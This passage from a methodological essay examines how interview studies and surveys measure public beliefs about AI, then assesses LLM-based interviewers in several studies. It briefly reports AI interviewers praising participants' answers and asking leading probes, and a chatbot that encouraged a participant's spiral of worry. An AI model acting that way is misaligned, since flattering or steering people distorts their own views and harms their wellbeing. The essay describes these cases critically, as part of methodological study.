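The objection to reporting counts is that readers may generalise from them. Someone citing the study can easily turn "fifteen of 21" into "71% of users". Small suggests describing 35 interviewees as "a set of 35 cases" rather than a "sample of n = 35", because sampling terms lead people to expect a representative study. Researchers can also overgeneralise without giving counts. *Generalization practices in qualitative research* (2010) reports that many articles in one journal, *The Qualitative Report*, drew general recommendations for practice or policy from only a few cases.

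In semi-structured interviews, counts may also record only who brought something up. For example, the West paper gives the views of only eleven of the 21 participants on whether local processing would change their attitude. Five of them said yes, but reporting this as "five of 21" would wrongly treat the other ten's silence as a no.

It seems best to leave out percentages and to give counts when everyone answered the same question, always with the number who answered. For anything that came up in only some interviews, "five people mentioned" is more accurate than "five people believed".

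### Three ways to generalise

Statistical inference uses a random sample to draw conclusions about a population. Researchers can calculate the likely error without knowing which characteristics matter, because random selection tends to balance even those that nobody thought of.

Small argues that random sampling does not make a few dozen interviews representative of a population. He imagines a student, Jane, who wants to know what working-class African Americans think about immigration. She phones 100 people at random, and 35 of them give her an interview. These 35 were willing to talk to a stranger for two hours, and Jane knows nothing about the people who refused, so she cannot adjust for the difference. Her sample is also too small, because she would need 385 people to estimate the answer to one yes-or-no question to within five percentage points. With 35, the margin would be about 17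 points even if nobody had refused.

To assess transferability, readers use the researchers' description of the participants and setting to judge how far a finding is likely to hold in a setting they know. They can also draw on knowledge that the researchers lack. For example, someone who runs a photo app in Brazil knows better than a team in Wisconsin whether the app's users would reason as P7 did. West and colleagues help such readers by publishing their interview protocol, screening form and follow-up survey, and by listing each participant's gender, age group, education and tech-savviness.

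Nobody can be sure which details matter when judging whether a participant's reasoning applies to other people. For P7, the answer may depend on how often people edit photos before posting or on the permissions information their phones display, but the participant table covers neither. Sensible readers could therefore reach opposite conclusions, and the study could not show who was right.

Small prefers case logic, which he adapts from Robert Yin's work on case studies. The researcher treats each interview as a separate case that can support or contradict an explanation, and chooses the next participant accordingly. Suppose the first interviewee is Marta, the invented bookkeeper, who leaves clients' names out of her prompts because she thinks the chatbot copies old letters. The researcher then looks for someone else who believes this and handles confidential information, to see whether they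 also leave names out. Small calls this literal replication. For theoretical replication, the researcher looks for people who should behave differently if the explanation is right, such as a bookkeeper who doesn't think the chatbot copies old letters. The questions become more specific as the explanation develops, and the interviews stop at saturation.

A small interview study can support a claim about how something works, for example that whether people withhold names depends on what they think happens to the text they enter. It doesn't measure how many people withhold names, so the participants need not resemble the population. A case that contradicts the claim is also more useful than it would be in a survey. If a bookkeeper withholds names because her employer told her to, the researcher has found a different reason for the same habit.

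Small goes too far, however, when he says that such findings deserve the same confidence as a long series of experiments. Experimenters can compare groups that received different treatments, while an interviewer often has to rely on people's own explanations. Those explanations can be badly wrong, as they were for the shoppers who denied that the position of the stockings had affected their choice. The interviewer also picks the next case and rewrites the questions, which makes it easier to find what she expects. She can reduce this risk by writing down her prediction before each interview and reporting the cases where it was wrong.

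A study also has to be designed for case logic from the start. West and colleagues selected participants for balance and took them all through the same five phases, so they cannot claim afterwards to have tested an explanation case by case. Their findings are better suited to showing that a belief exists and to making careful judgements about transferability.

### Who gets studied

The limits of a sample become more serious when many studies share them. In 2010, Joseph Henrich, Steven Heine and Ara Norenzayan pointed out psychology's reliance on people from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic ("WEIRD") countries. *WEIRD ICWSM* (2024), which extends this work to social computing, cites their figures that 96% of participants came from groups making up 12% of the world's population.

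In 2021, Sebastian Linxen and colleagues made a similar count for CHI, the human-computer interaction conference where West and colleagues later published. According to *How WEIRD is Usable Privacy and Security Research?* (2023), they examined the participants in 2,768 papers from 2016 to 2020. About 73% of the participant samples came from Western countries, although the non-Western share was growing. Convenience probably explains much of this skew. *WEIRD FAccTs* (2023) reports that 81% of CHI papers studied people in the country where the authors worked.

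Counting studies by country does not show who in each country took part. The West study counts as American whether its participants are professors or bus drivers. *Not Only WEIRD but "Uncanny"?* (2023), a review of research on how people interact with robots, also looked at education. Among the studies the reviewers could classify by education, 239 had highly educated participants and 46 did not. The West sample's skew toward people with degrees is therefore not unusual.

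A study that leaves out people with little schooling can miss both their explanations and their difficulties with the researchers' wording. If all 20 participants know what "data" means in machine learning, the researchers may not notice that their main question depends on knowing this. Someone else might take the word to mean a mobile phone's data allowance and answer a different question.

Researchers who interview only people who use AI miss the beliefs that keep others away. Suppose some people avoid TikTok because they think its camera is always on. Researchers who recruit only Instagram or TikTok users will rarely meet them, and may conclude that suspicion of the camera seldom affects behaviour. P8, who had deleted TikTok before the interview, provides a little evidence about this group. Researchers could reserve a quarter of their interviews for people who have stopped using a product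 or have never tried it, and ask them what they think it does.

### Finding beliefs first and counting them second

Risk communicators had a similar problem in the 1990s. Before writing a leaflet about radon or climate change, they needed to know what people wrongly believed and which of these beliefs were common enough to address. In *Mental Models Interviews*, Morgan, Fischhoff and colleagues (2001) start with a diagram of what experts know about the risk and use it to guide the interview topics. The interviewer encourages people to talk as much as possible while introducing as few outside ideas and terms as possible. In the book's next chapter, *Confirmatory Questionnaires*, they explain that a hundred or more such interviews could give fairly accurate estimates of how common each belief is but would cost too much, so they use closed questions in a larger survey instead.

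The order matters because experts are bad at guessing what other people believe. Bruine de Bruin and Bostrom recall interviews from the early 1990s that began by asking people to talk about climate change. People mentioned the ozone hole and aerosol cans but rarely energy use. In another project, people expected smart meters to tell them how much electricity each appliance used. If the interviewers had begun by explaining what the meters were for, they would have corrected this mistake without learning that people made it.

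A study of chatbot beliefs could follow the same design:

1. With AI experts, list what people need to know to use a chatbot sensibly, such as that it can invent facts and that the company may keep what they type.
2. Interview about 20 varied people, including some who never use chatbots, before teaching or showing them anything.
3. Turn each belief into a short statement in participants' own words, such as "It copies its answers from things other people have written."
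4. Ask ten new people what each statement means to them, and rewrite any that they misunderstand.
5. Ask a random sample of about 1,000 adults whether each statement is true or false, with "don't know" as an option and space for other explanations.

If everyone in the sample responds, the margin of error will be about three percentage points for the whole sample and ten points for a group of 100, such as people who have never used a chatbot. If one person in ten writes an explanation that did not come up in the interviews, the researchers should do a few more interviews.

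Bruine de Bruin and Bostrom recommend true-or-false statements because the options in a multiple-choice question are more likely to give away the answer. To check whether people agree with whatever they read, the researchers can give a random half of the sample a statement that the system copies its answers and the other half the opposite statement, "It writes each answer from scratch." If 45% of the first half and 60% of the second agree with their statement, the total is 105%, so some people would probably have agreed with either. Repeated exposure to false statements can make people remember them as true, so the survey should end with the correct answers.

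More than 100 papers had used some part of this approach by 2014, according to *Evaluating the Mental Models Approach to Developing a Risk Communication*, but only 12 tested a leaflet or other material produced with it against an alternative. All 12 found an improvement on at least some measures, and five of them used random assignment. These results are encouraging for people who write leaflets, but they do not show how accurately the surveys counted beliefs.

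Shortcuts in the first stage can leave gaps in the survey that follows. *Mental models of the sixth mass extinction* used focus groups, along with expert interviews and a literature review, to develop a survey of 739 UK adults. Focus groups are quicker than individual interviews, but Bruine de Bruin and Bostrom warn that participants tend to hold back beliefs that the rest of the group doesn't share. Someone who thinks employees type a chatbot's replies might keep quiet, and the survey would then have no question about that belief.

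### What two UK surveys add

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), the survey that asked about specific applications instead of AI in general, shows what a careful survey can do that interviews cannot. Its participants answered in October and November 2024 and came from a panel whose members had been invited at random. Of the participants, 222 took part by phone because they did not use the internet or preferred to talk. The researchers also included extra Black and Asian people, and extra people with low incomes or few digital skills.

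Forty percent of the public had used a large language model for at least one of the tasks in the survey. Overall, 39% of people were concerned about police use of facial recognition, compared with 57% of Black people. Although only 198 Black people took part, against a target of 380, the 18-point gap is too large to be due to chance. An interview study of 21 people might include one or two Black participants, so it could not have measured this gap.

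In the survey, 39% of people did not want to use a language model to help with job applications. The Ada Lovelace Institute says the questionnaire had no room to ask why, but suggests that some may think the task needs human expertise, while others may lack access or confidence. People who were closed to this use were more likely to lack basic digital skills than those who had tried it or were open to it (27% against 16%). Twenty interviews with people who were closed to it could reveal what they expect to go wrong.

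*Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026) surveyed 2,002 adults in December 2025. Among people who used language models at least weekly, 31% turned to them for personal or emotional support at least occasionally. In the whole sample, 77% felt enthusiastic about the possible benefits of chatbots and 70% felt worried about the risks, so at least 47% must have felt both. We can't tell from the percentages whether these people liked one use and feared another or had mixed feelings about the same use, but an interviewer could ask them.

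This survey also shows that a large sample can be skewed. Its sample matched the UK population by age, gender and region, but the participants were volunteers on Prolific, a website for paid online studies. Nearly 59% had a degree, and 93% had used a language model. Enock and Margetts note that other surveys found much lower use, including 58% in a 2026 study by Ipsos for the BBC. They caution that the usage rates they found are unlikely to represent the country, and present the results mainly as evidence of how users behave.

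The skew may also affect the attitudes measured. On a scale from 0 (more harms than benefits) to 100 (more benefits than harms), the average was 56.7, and weekly users scored about 19 points higher than other people of similar age, gender, education and politics. Weekly users made up about 68% of the sample, compared with 35% of the public in the BBC study. If they had made up only 35% of the sample, the average would have been roughly 50.5, very close to the midpoint. This correction is crude, but it suggests that the slightly positive result may be due in large part to who signed up.

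Random selection does not fully remove the problem, because people can still refuse. Ipsos' *Public Attitudes to Science Survey 2025* (2026) invited by letter up to two adults at each of 22,756 random addresses and received 5,281 responses, including 634 on paper. Many people who started the survey online gave up, most often at the first set of questions, which asked for three words that came to mind about science or the people who work in it. Open questions like this are easy to ask in an interview but can lead people to abandon a large survey.

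### How quickly the findings date

Figures on how many people use language models go out of date fastest. In the UK, 40% of people in the Ada Lovelace survey had used one, compared with 58% in the BBC study little more than a year later. Differences in the questions and samples may explain part of the rise, but are unlikely to explain all of it. Enock and Margetts published their results seven months after collecting the data, and say the patterns are likely to change.

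A software update can make findings about a particular product outdated. If TikTok removed its age model, for example, a participant who said that the app does not estimate ages would then be right. A more general version of the finding might last longer. P8's surprise suggests that some people do not expect a camera to analyse anything until they press record, and researchers could test that idea with another app years later.

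People also seem to remain unaware of systems they never see. The Ada Lovelace Institute found that awareness of AI in welfare and loan decisions had not risen significantly since its 2022/23 survey, even though such systems had become more common in public services. Concern changed more, with the share of people concerned about AI in welfare decisions rising from 44% to 59%. The first survey did not cover Northern Ireland and the samples differed in other ways, so the institute treats such comparisons as signs of a trend, not proof. The Facebook interviews of 2013 and the TikTok demonstrations of 2024 were small studies and cannot show that the public is equally unaware today, but they also suggest that people keep overlooking processes that leave no visible trace.

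Beliefs about companies' motives may also last through many product updates. P11 reasoned that the apps must profit from whatever they look for, and this reasoning does not depend on what any particular model does. It could change after a new law or a scandal, though, so researchers still need to check it.

Repeating a small interview study is a poor way to measure changes in public beliefs. If 15 of 21 people held a belief in 2024 and only 9 of 21 new participants held it in 2026, the drop could be due to chance (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.12). A repeated survey is better for tracking known beliefs, while new interviews can find beliefs that emerged after the survey was written.

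## Using an AI system as the interviewer

Interview studies stay small mainly because each interview takes an hour or more of a trained person's time. Software based on a large language model can do most of that work. It asks questions by text or voice, follows up on the answers and can interview many people at once. *AI Conversational Interviewing*, a German study of views on migration, collected its data from 571 people in about five weeks. If one person in a hundred would voice a certain belief, the chance of hearing it at least once is 19% with 21 interviews and over 99% with 571. This advantage depends on the software getting people to say what they believe.

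### How the software runs an interview

Gårdhus, Vitsakis and colleagues (2026), in *AInterviewer*, describe an open-source system that works from a researcher's guide. The guide contains the main questions in order, some example probes and notes on what the study is about. For each main question, the software goes through four steps:

1. It checks whether the participant has already answered the question, and can reword it if so.
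2. It asks the question, word for word if the researcher requires this.
3. A language model writes a probe based on the answer, the conversation so far and the examples in the guide.
4. The software keeps probing until it judges that it has asked enough or that the participant does not want to answer.

Suppose the interview guide includes a question about what happens between sending a chatbot a message and seeing the reply, and a participant writes, "It searches." A good probe would be "What does it search?" If the model's probe is instead "Does it search the internet or a database?", the question suggests two answers, and the researcher may not notice until she reads the transcript.

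Researchers can first test the interview guide on simulated participants, which are also language models, but they still need to pilot it with people. *InterviewPlayground* (2026) found that human participants were less likely than simulated ones to tell an AI interviewer that a question made them uncomfortable. The people often reported their discomfort in a survey afterwards instead.

### Anthropic's two studies

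In a study published in December 2025, Anthropic used websites for paid online tasks to recruit 1,250 professionals: 1,000 from a general mix of occupations, 125 scientists and 125 people in creative work. Claude drafted the interview plan, which researchers edited, and then interviewed each person by text for 10 to 15 minutes. Afterwards, 97.6% of participants rated their satisfaction at 5 or more out of 7, and 99.1% said they would recommend the format. These ratings show that people liked the interview, but they don't measure its depth.

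Anthropic lists several limits of these interviews. The participants were recruited online and may have been more experienced with AI or more positive about it than other workers, and most were from Western countries. The software could not hear their tone of voice or see their faces. The interviews also covered only one point in time and relied on people's own accounts, which differed from Anthropic's usage data.

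In the second, far larger study, Anthropic invited users of its Claude website to an interview of similar length. Over one week in December 2025, 80,508 people in 159 countries took part, in 70 languages. One person working 40 hours a week would need about eight years to conduct that many interviews. According to Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, published in March 2026, the AI interviewer asked everyone a set list of questions and adapted its follow-ups to their answers. Claude then sorted the answers, recording one main wish for each person and as many worries as applied. The most common wish was to do better work (19%), and the most common worry was that AI is unreliable (27%).

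Many people began by talking about productivity. When the interviewer asked what being more productive would make possible, some said they wanted more time with their families. But this question invites people to name something beyond work, so without it, the share whose main wish was free time might have been lower than 11%.

Anthropic notes that participants were active Claude users and that the interviewer asked about hopes before worries. The order matters for one of the main findings, that people who mentioned a benefit of AI often mentioned the matching harm too, because the interviewer had asked them what developments would go against the vision they had just described. Anthropic argues that question order should have had a roughly uniform effect, but the overlap varied from 1.6 to 3 times the baseline rate across five topics. This is a reasonable argument that order doesn't fully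 explain the overlap, though order could still have increased it in all five.

### An experiment with 41 students

Neither study had a comparison group with human interviewers. Guven and colleagues compared human and AI interviewers by randomly assigning university students to one or the other for an interview about seeking help with their studies. The two human interviewers had some training but were not experts. The AI system used OpenHermes 2.5, a small open model that ran on the researchers' own equipment. The human and AI interviewers used the same interview guide and the same typed chat, with participants in an adjacent room. Participants knew whether their interviewer was a person or an AI system.

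| | AI interviewer (20 interviews) | Human interviewer (21 interviews) |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of questions | 31 | 14 |
| Average text per interview | 3,244 characters | 1,968 characters |
| Average text per answer | 112 characters | 150 characters |
| Median duration | 28.9 minutes | 28.3 minutes |
| Average time to produce a question | 3 seconds | 39 seconds |
| Average specificity, from 1 to 5 | 3.6 | 3.8 |
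| Average relevance, from 1 to 5 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Participants who skipped a question | 5 | 0 |

The AI system drew 65% more text than human interviewers did because it asked more than twice as many questions in about the same time. The guide partly determined the number of questions, since seven of the 20 AI interviews reached the maximum of 44. Individual answers were longer with human interviewers, but that difference could be due to chance after correction for the number of comparisons.

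Ten answers in which a participant works through one explanation may reveal more than thirty short answers about a chatbot, so more text is not necessarily better evidence. Automatic measures of quality can also mislead. *What Makes a Good Response?* (2026) examined 343 interview transcripts and found that clarity and a measure of informativeness based on how surprising the words are did not significantly predict response quality, though both are often used to evaluate interviewing software.

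The difference in specificity was not statistically significant, but this does not show that the two kinds of interviewer were equally good. The confidence interval runs from a 0.71-point advantage for humans to a 0.36-point advantage for the AI. On this scale, 3 means some detail and 4 means substantial detail, so an advantage of 0.7 would matter. By a rough calculation, if human interviewers were half a point better, an experiment of this size with the same correction would miss the difference about half the time. The evidence for equal relevance is much stronger, because the confidence interval for relevance excludes any difference larger than about a tenth of a point, but the relevance measure could hardly distinguish good answers from adequate ones.

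The specificity result is less favourable to the AI when the first day of the experiment is taken into account. That day, the system repeated questions, and in one interview it produced long off-topic passages. Guven and colleagues discarded all four of the day's AI interviews and revised the system, so the results apply only to the revised version. They kept the day's four human interviews, which were less specific than later ones (3.21 against 3.88). Without the first day, the interval extends to a human advantage of 0.94 points.

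Five participants skipped a total of 22 questions, all when the AI was the interviewer. They may have found it easier to refuse a machine, treated the interview more like a survey or grown tired of repetitive probes. The experiment does not show which explanation is right. It is good for participants to be able to refuse without embarrassment, but in a study of how people think chatbots work, those who skip the hardest question may be the ones most confused by the subject.

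The experiment also did not test expert human interviewers, who might have probed better. Typing put the human interviewers at a disadvantage because they had to read each answer and write a question while the participant waited. They could not use tone of voice, and the guide had no introduction to build rapport. Guven and colleagues expect human interviewers to have a larger advantage face to face. *AI Conversational Interviewing* cites earlier research in which AI interviewers collected less rich data than experts did.

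A larger model might do better than OpenHermes, but newer models are not always better interviewers. When the German team switched from GPT-4o to GPT-5 in a pre-test, the interviews lost focus and became much too long because the model asked too many probes. The team went back to GPT-4o, which it had already tested its instructions with. Guven's students were also describing their own experiences, and asking people to explain a technology they have never thought about may require more patience and better probes.

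### Whether an interviewer needs a standpoint

In *Qualitative Researchers Point Out The Limitations of AI's Contributions*, Cotter, De and Kumar (2026) argue that Anthropic's interviewer can collect qualitative data but cannot carry out qualitative inquiry, and that better software would not solve this problem. A human interviewer has a standpoint shaped by her life and her relationship to the participant. Someone who grew up poor, for example, may find it easier to discuss debt with an interviewer from a similar background. A human interviewer can also reflect on how her role affects the conversation, as Cotter and colleagues do when they consider how being professors influences what students tell them. Software has no life history and, they argue, cannot reflect on its part in the exchange, but it is still not neutral, because it can reproduce stereotypes from its training data.

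Many participants in interviews about AI are afraid of seeming ignorant. A human interviewer can reassure them by saying that she used to find chatbots confusing too, but an AI interviewer cannot honestly say this.

Defenders of AI interviewers mostly make weaker claims than the ones this objection attacks. *AI Conversational Interviewing* presents the method as an addition to surveys and human interviews, and credits human researchers with "unique empathic qualities". It claims that the software can collect reasons in participants' own words, from enough participants to compare groups. Guven and colleagues likewise say that experts remain the right choice wherever resources permit. Neither claim requires the software to understand the people it interviews. For a study with hundreds of participants, the realistic alternative is often a questionnaire, and a questionnaire also lacks a standpoint.

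The objection is stronger against Anthropic, which calls its 80,508 interviews "rich" and the work "a new form of social science". Its researchers can reflect on the questions they chose and how they interpreted the answers. But the software asked the follow-up questions, so the researchers cannot explain why it asked a particular one. At best, they can check the transcripts for places where it steered people.

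Cotter and colleagues are less convincing when they say that the software only executes fixed instructions, since its probes depend on what the participant has just said. Researchers can test how good those probes are. In *When the Interviewer Is a Bot*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) had a voice system interview 15 students about their use of AI tools, then classified all 428 of its turns. Only 21 turns (4.9%) asked the student to go deeper into an answer. Although the system's instructions were to ask one question at a time, 66 of the 230 turns with a question contained two or more, and students frequently answered only the first.

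Five of the 15 students felt more comfortable because nobody was watching or judging them. One who spoke English as a second language liked that the system did not seem confused. But another student saw no need "to delve deeper" into the answers without a person there. Not having a human listener can therefore make people more willing to speak but less willing to elaborate. The researchers built the system themselves. It used an OpenAI model from June 2025, so the exact rates may not apply to newer models.

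### Experience in software engineering and with voice

In *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (Gheyi, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026), participants also liked the format more than the follow-up questions. The researchers gave software professionals and students in Brazil a link to a customised version of ChatGPT, which interviewed them by voice for 10 to 15 minutes. They received 66 submissions within three days. Sixty participants (91%) rated the experience positively, but only 13 (20%) said that follow-up questions had helped them give more detail. Nineteen found the questions too generic. The ratings come only from people who finished the interview, and the researchers did not record how many started and gave up.

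The researchers received summaries written by ChatGPT instead of full transcripts. One submission contained no usable content, and two did not match the interview the participant had supposedly taken. Even an accurate summary would be a poor record for a study of lay beliefs, because it could leave out how people explain their views. Derek, the invented van driver, compared a chatbot's bluffing to his brother-in-law's directions, but a summary might reduce this to "concerned about accuracy".

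Voice makes it easier for people who dislike typing to take part, but it adds errors. When one of Gheyi's participants coughed, the system treated it as an answer. Tirumala, Jain and colleagues (2025) reviewed the evidence on voice interviewers in *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* and reported that live speech recognition got about 11% of words wrong on average, compared with about 5% for the best English systems when transcription doesn't have to be live. At 11%, an 18-word answer would contain about two errors, and a probe based on a misheard word can take the conversation in the wrong direction. Transcribing the recording again later corrects the record, but by then the system has already asked the probe.

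The review also found that the software was poor at detecting emotion and that the evidence on the software's follow-up questions was inconclusive. It still rated AI interviewers above older automated phone systems, which play recorded questions and cannot probe. Three of the review's four authors work at the company VKL Research. Speech recognition may have improved since 2025.

### When AI asks about AI

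When a study asks what people think AI can do, an AI interviewer also demonstrates the technology to participants, whereas in a study of migration it is only a tool. The blog post *anthropic research subject #80,508* reproduces one participant's conversation with Anthropic's interviewer, which introduced itself with the words "Yes, I'm an AI asking about AI."

An AI interviewer's behaviour may affect what participants say about AI, even if they began the interview with the same beliefs. A participant asked what chatbots cannot do may be more likely to say "understand people" if the interviewer has just cut her off mid-sentence than if it has just summarised her answer accurately. Some of Zhang's students also formed theories about the interviewer itself. One assumed that it followed a script, although the software generated most of its turns, and concluded that such systems suit interviews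 that never depart from the script.

The interviewer can also influence beliefs through praise. *SparkMe* (2026) defines a leading question as one that introduces new content, contains a presupposition or evaluates the participant's response. By that definition, the interviewer in the blog post led the participant repeatedly. When the participant wrote that talking to a language model is more like talking to yourself, the interviewer called this "a profound insight". The participant's remark was part of their mental model, and a researcher would have wanted a neutral probe, such as "In what way?" Zhang and colleagues are less strict, accepting praise for a participant's effort but not agreement with a claim, as when their system told a student that AI "could definitely speed up learning processes". One published transcript is not enough to tell how often Anthropic's interviewer did this.

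In its larger study, Anthropic used its own product to interview its customers about AI and then sort their answers. Some people may have been polite about AI because they were talking to one. The company acknowledges in its first study that knowing the interviewer was an AI could have changed people's answers. That knowledge could also have made some people more critical, since they didn't have to worry about hurting the interviewer's feelings. Participants did complain about unreliability and lost jobs, so politeness cannot have kept everyone from criticizing AI, but nobody knows how much it affected the percentages.

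People who avoid AI are unlikely to accept an interview invitation that appears inside a chatbot. Anthropic (2026) reached some of them with a separate survey, the Anthropic Public Record, for which the polling company YouGov questioned 51,993 Americans in November and December 2025. In that survey, 64% of respondents worried that AI would lead to job losses, including 70% of those who did not use AI at all and 54% of those who used it daily at work. Only 15% of respondents trusted AI companies to decide how the technology is developed and used, and people who distrust these companies may be reluctant to speak openly to an AI company's interviewer.

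A larger sample does not correct bias caused by who is interviewed or by leading probes. If researchers asked 80,508 daily work users the same survey question, they would get about 54%, with a margin of error of 0.3 percentage points. As an estimate for all Americans, that result would be ten points too low, but the small margin would make it look trustworthy. Similarly, repeating a leading probe 80,000 times would measure its effect more precisely without removing it.

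Large numbers of participants make it easier to test for the interviewer's influence. Researchers could randomly assign half the participants to sort cards about what chatbots can and cannot do before the AI interview, and the other half to sort them afterwards. About 400 people in each half would usually be enough to detect a ten-point shift. The test would miss any influence of the invitation, because both halves would already know that an AI would interview them.

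### Choosing software, a person or both

An AI interviewer suits short text interviews on a low-risk subject when the researchers already know the main kinds of answer and want to hear from several hundred people. For example, it could ask people where they got the idea that chatbots copy stored replies. The researchers should have it ask the main questions word for word, limit the number of probes, and forbid it to evaluate answers. They also need to read a sample of complete transcripts, since Zhang's system often failed to follow a simple instruction.

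A person should conduct the first interviews, when nobody yet knows what participants will say, and any interview that may become distressing. Gheyi and colleagues advise against relying on AI interviews alone for sensitive topics. The participant in the blog post reported spending a few days in a bad mental state after a chatbot encouraged a spiral of worry. The AI interviewer thanked the participant and asked how AI systems should be designed to avoid such harm. A human interviewer could have paused the study and asked whether the participant was all right now.

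Privacy also affects the choice. A system that runs on the researchers' own computers, like Guven's, keeps the conversation from an outside company and lets other teams repeat the study with the same model. If a company runs the interviewer, the consent form should explain what else it may do with the answers. Anthropic, for example, says in its privacy notice that it may combine interview responses with aggregated summaries of how people use Claude. Publishing transcripts can also reveal who participants are. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026) showed that some scientists in Anthropic's first study could be identified from their published interviews, even though the company had removed details.

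For a study of what the public believes about chatbots, it would be best to use both human and chatbot interviewers. A person could interview the first 20 people and base the interview guide on their answers. The chatbot could then interview 500 more by text. Afterward, those people could fill out a short survey, without the chatbot, about which questions made them uncomfortable. A researcher could call back ten people whose answers were puzzling or who skipped the question about how chatbots work.

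People who refuse to talk to an AI would need a human interviewer in the second stage too. But if only they had one, any difference between their answers and those of AI users could come from the interviewer rather than their beliefs. The researchers should therefore randomly assign some of the willing AI users to a human interviewer who asks the same questions, also by text, and compare those users' answers with those the software collected.
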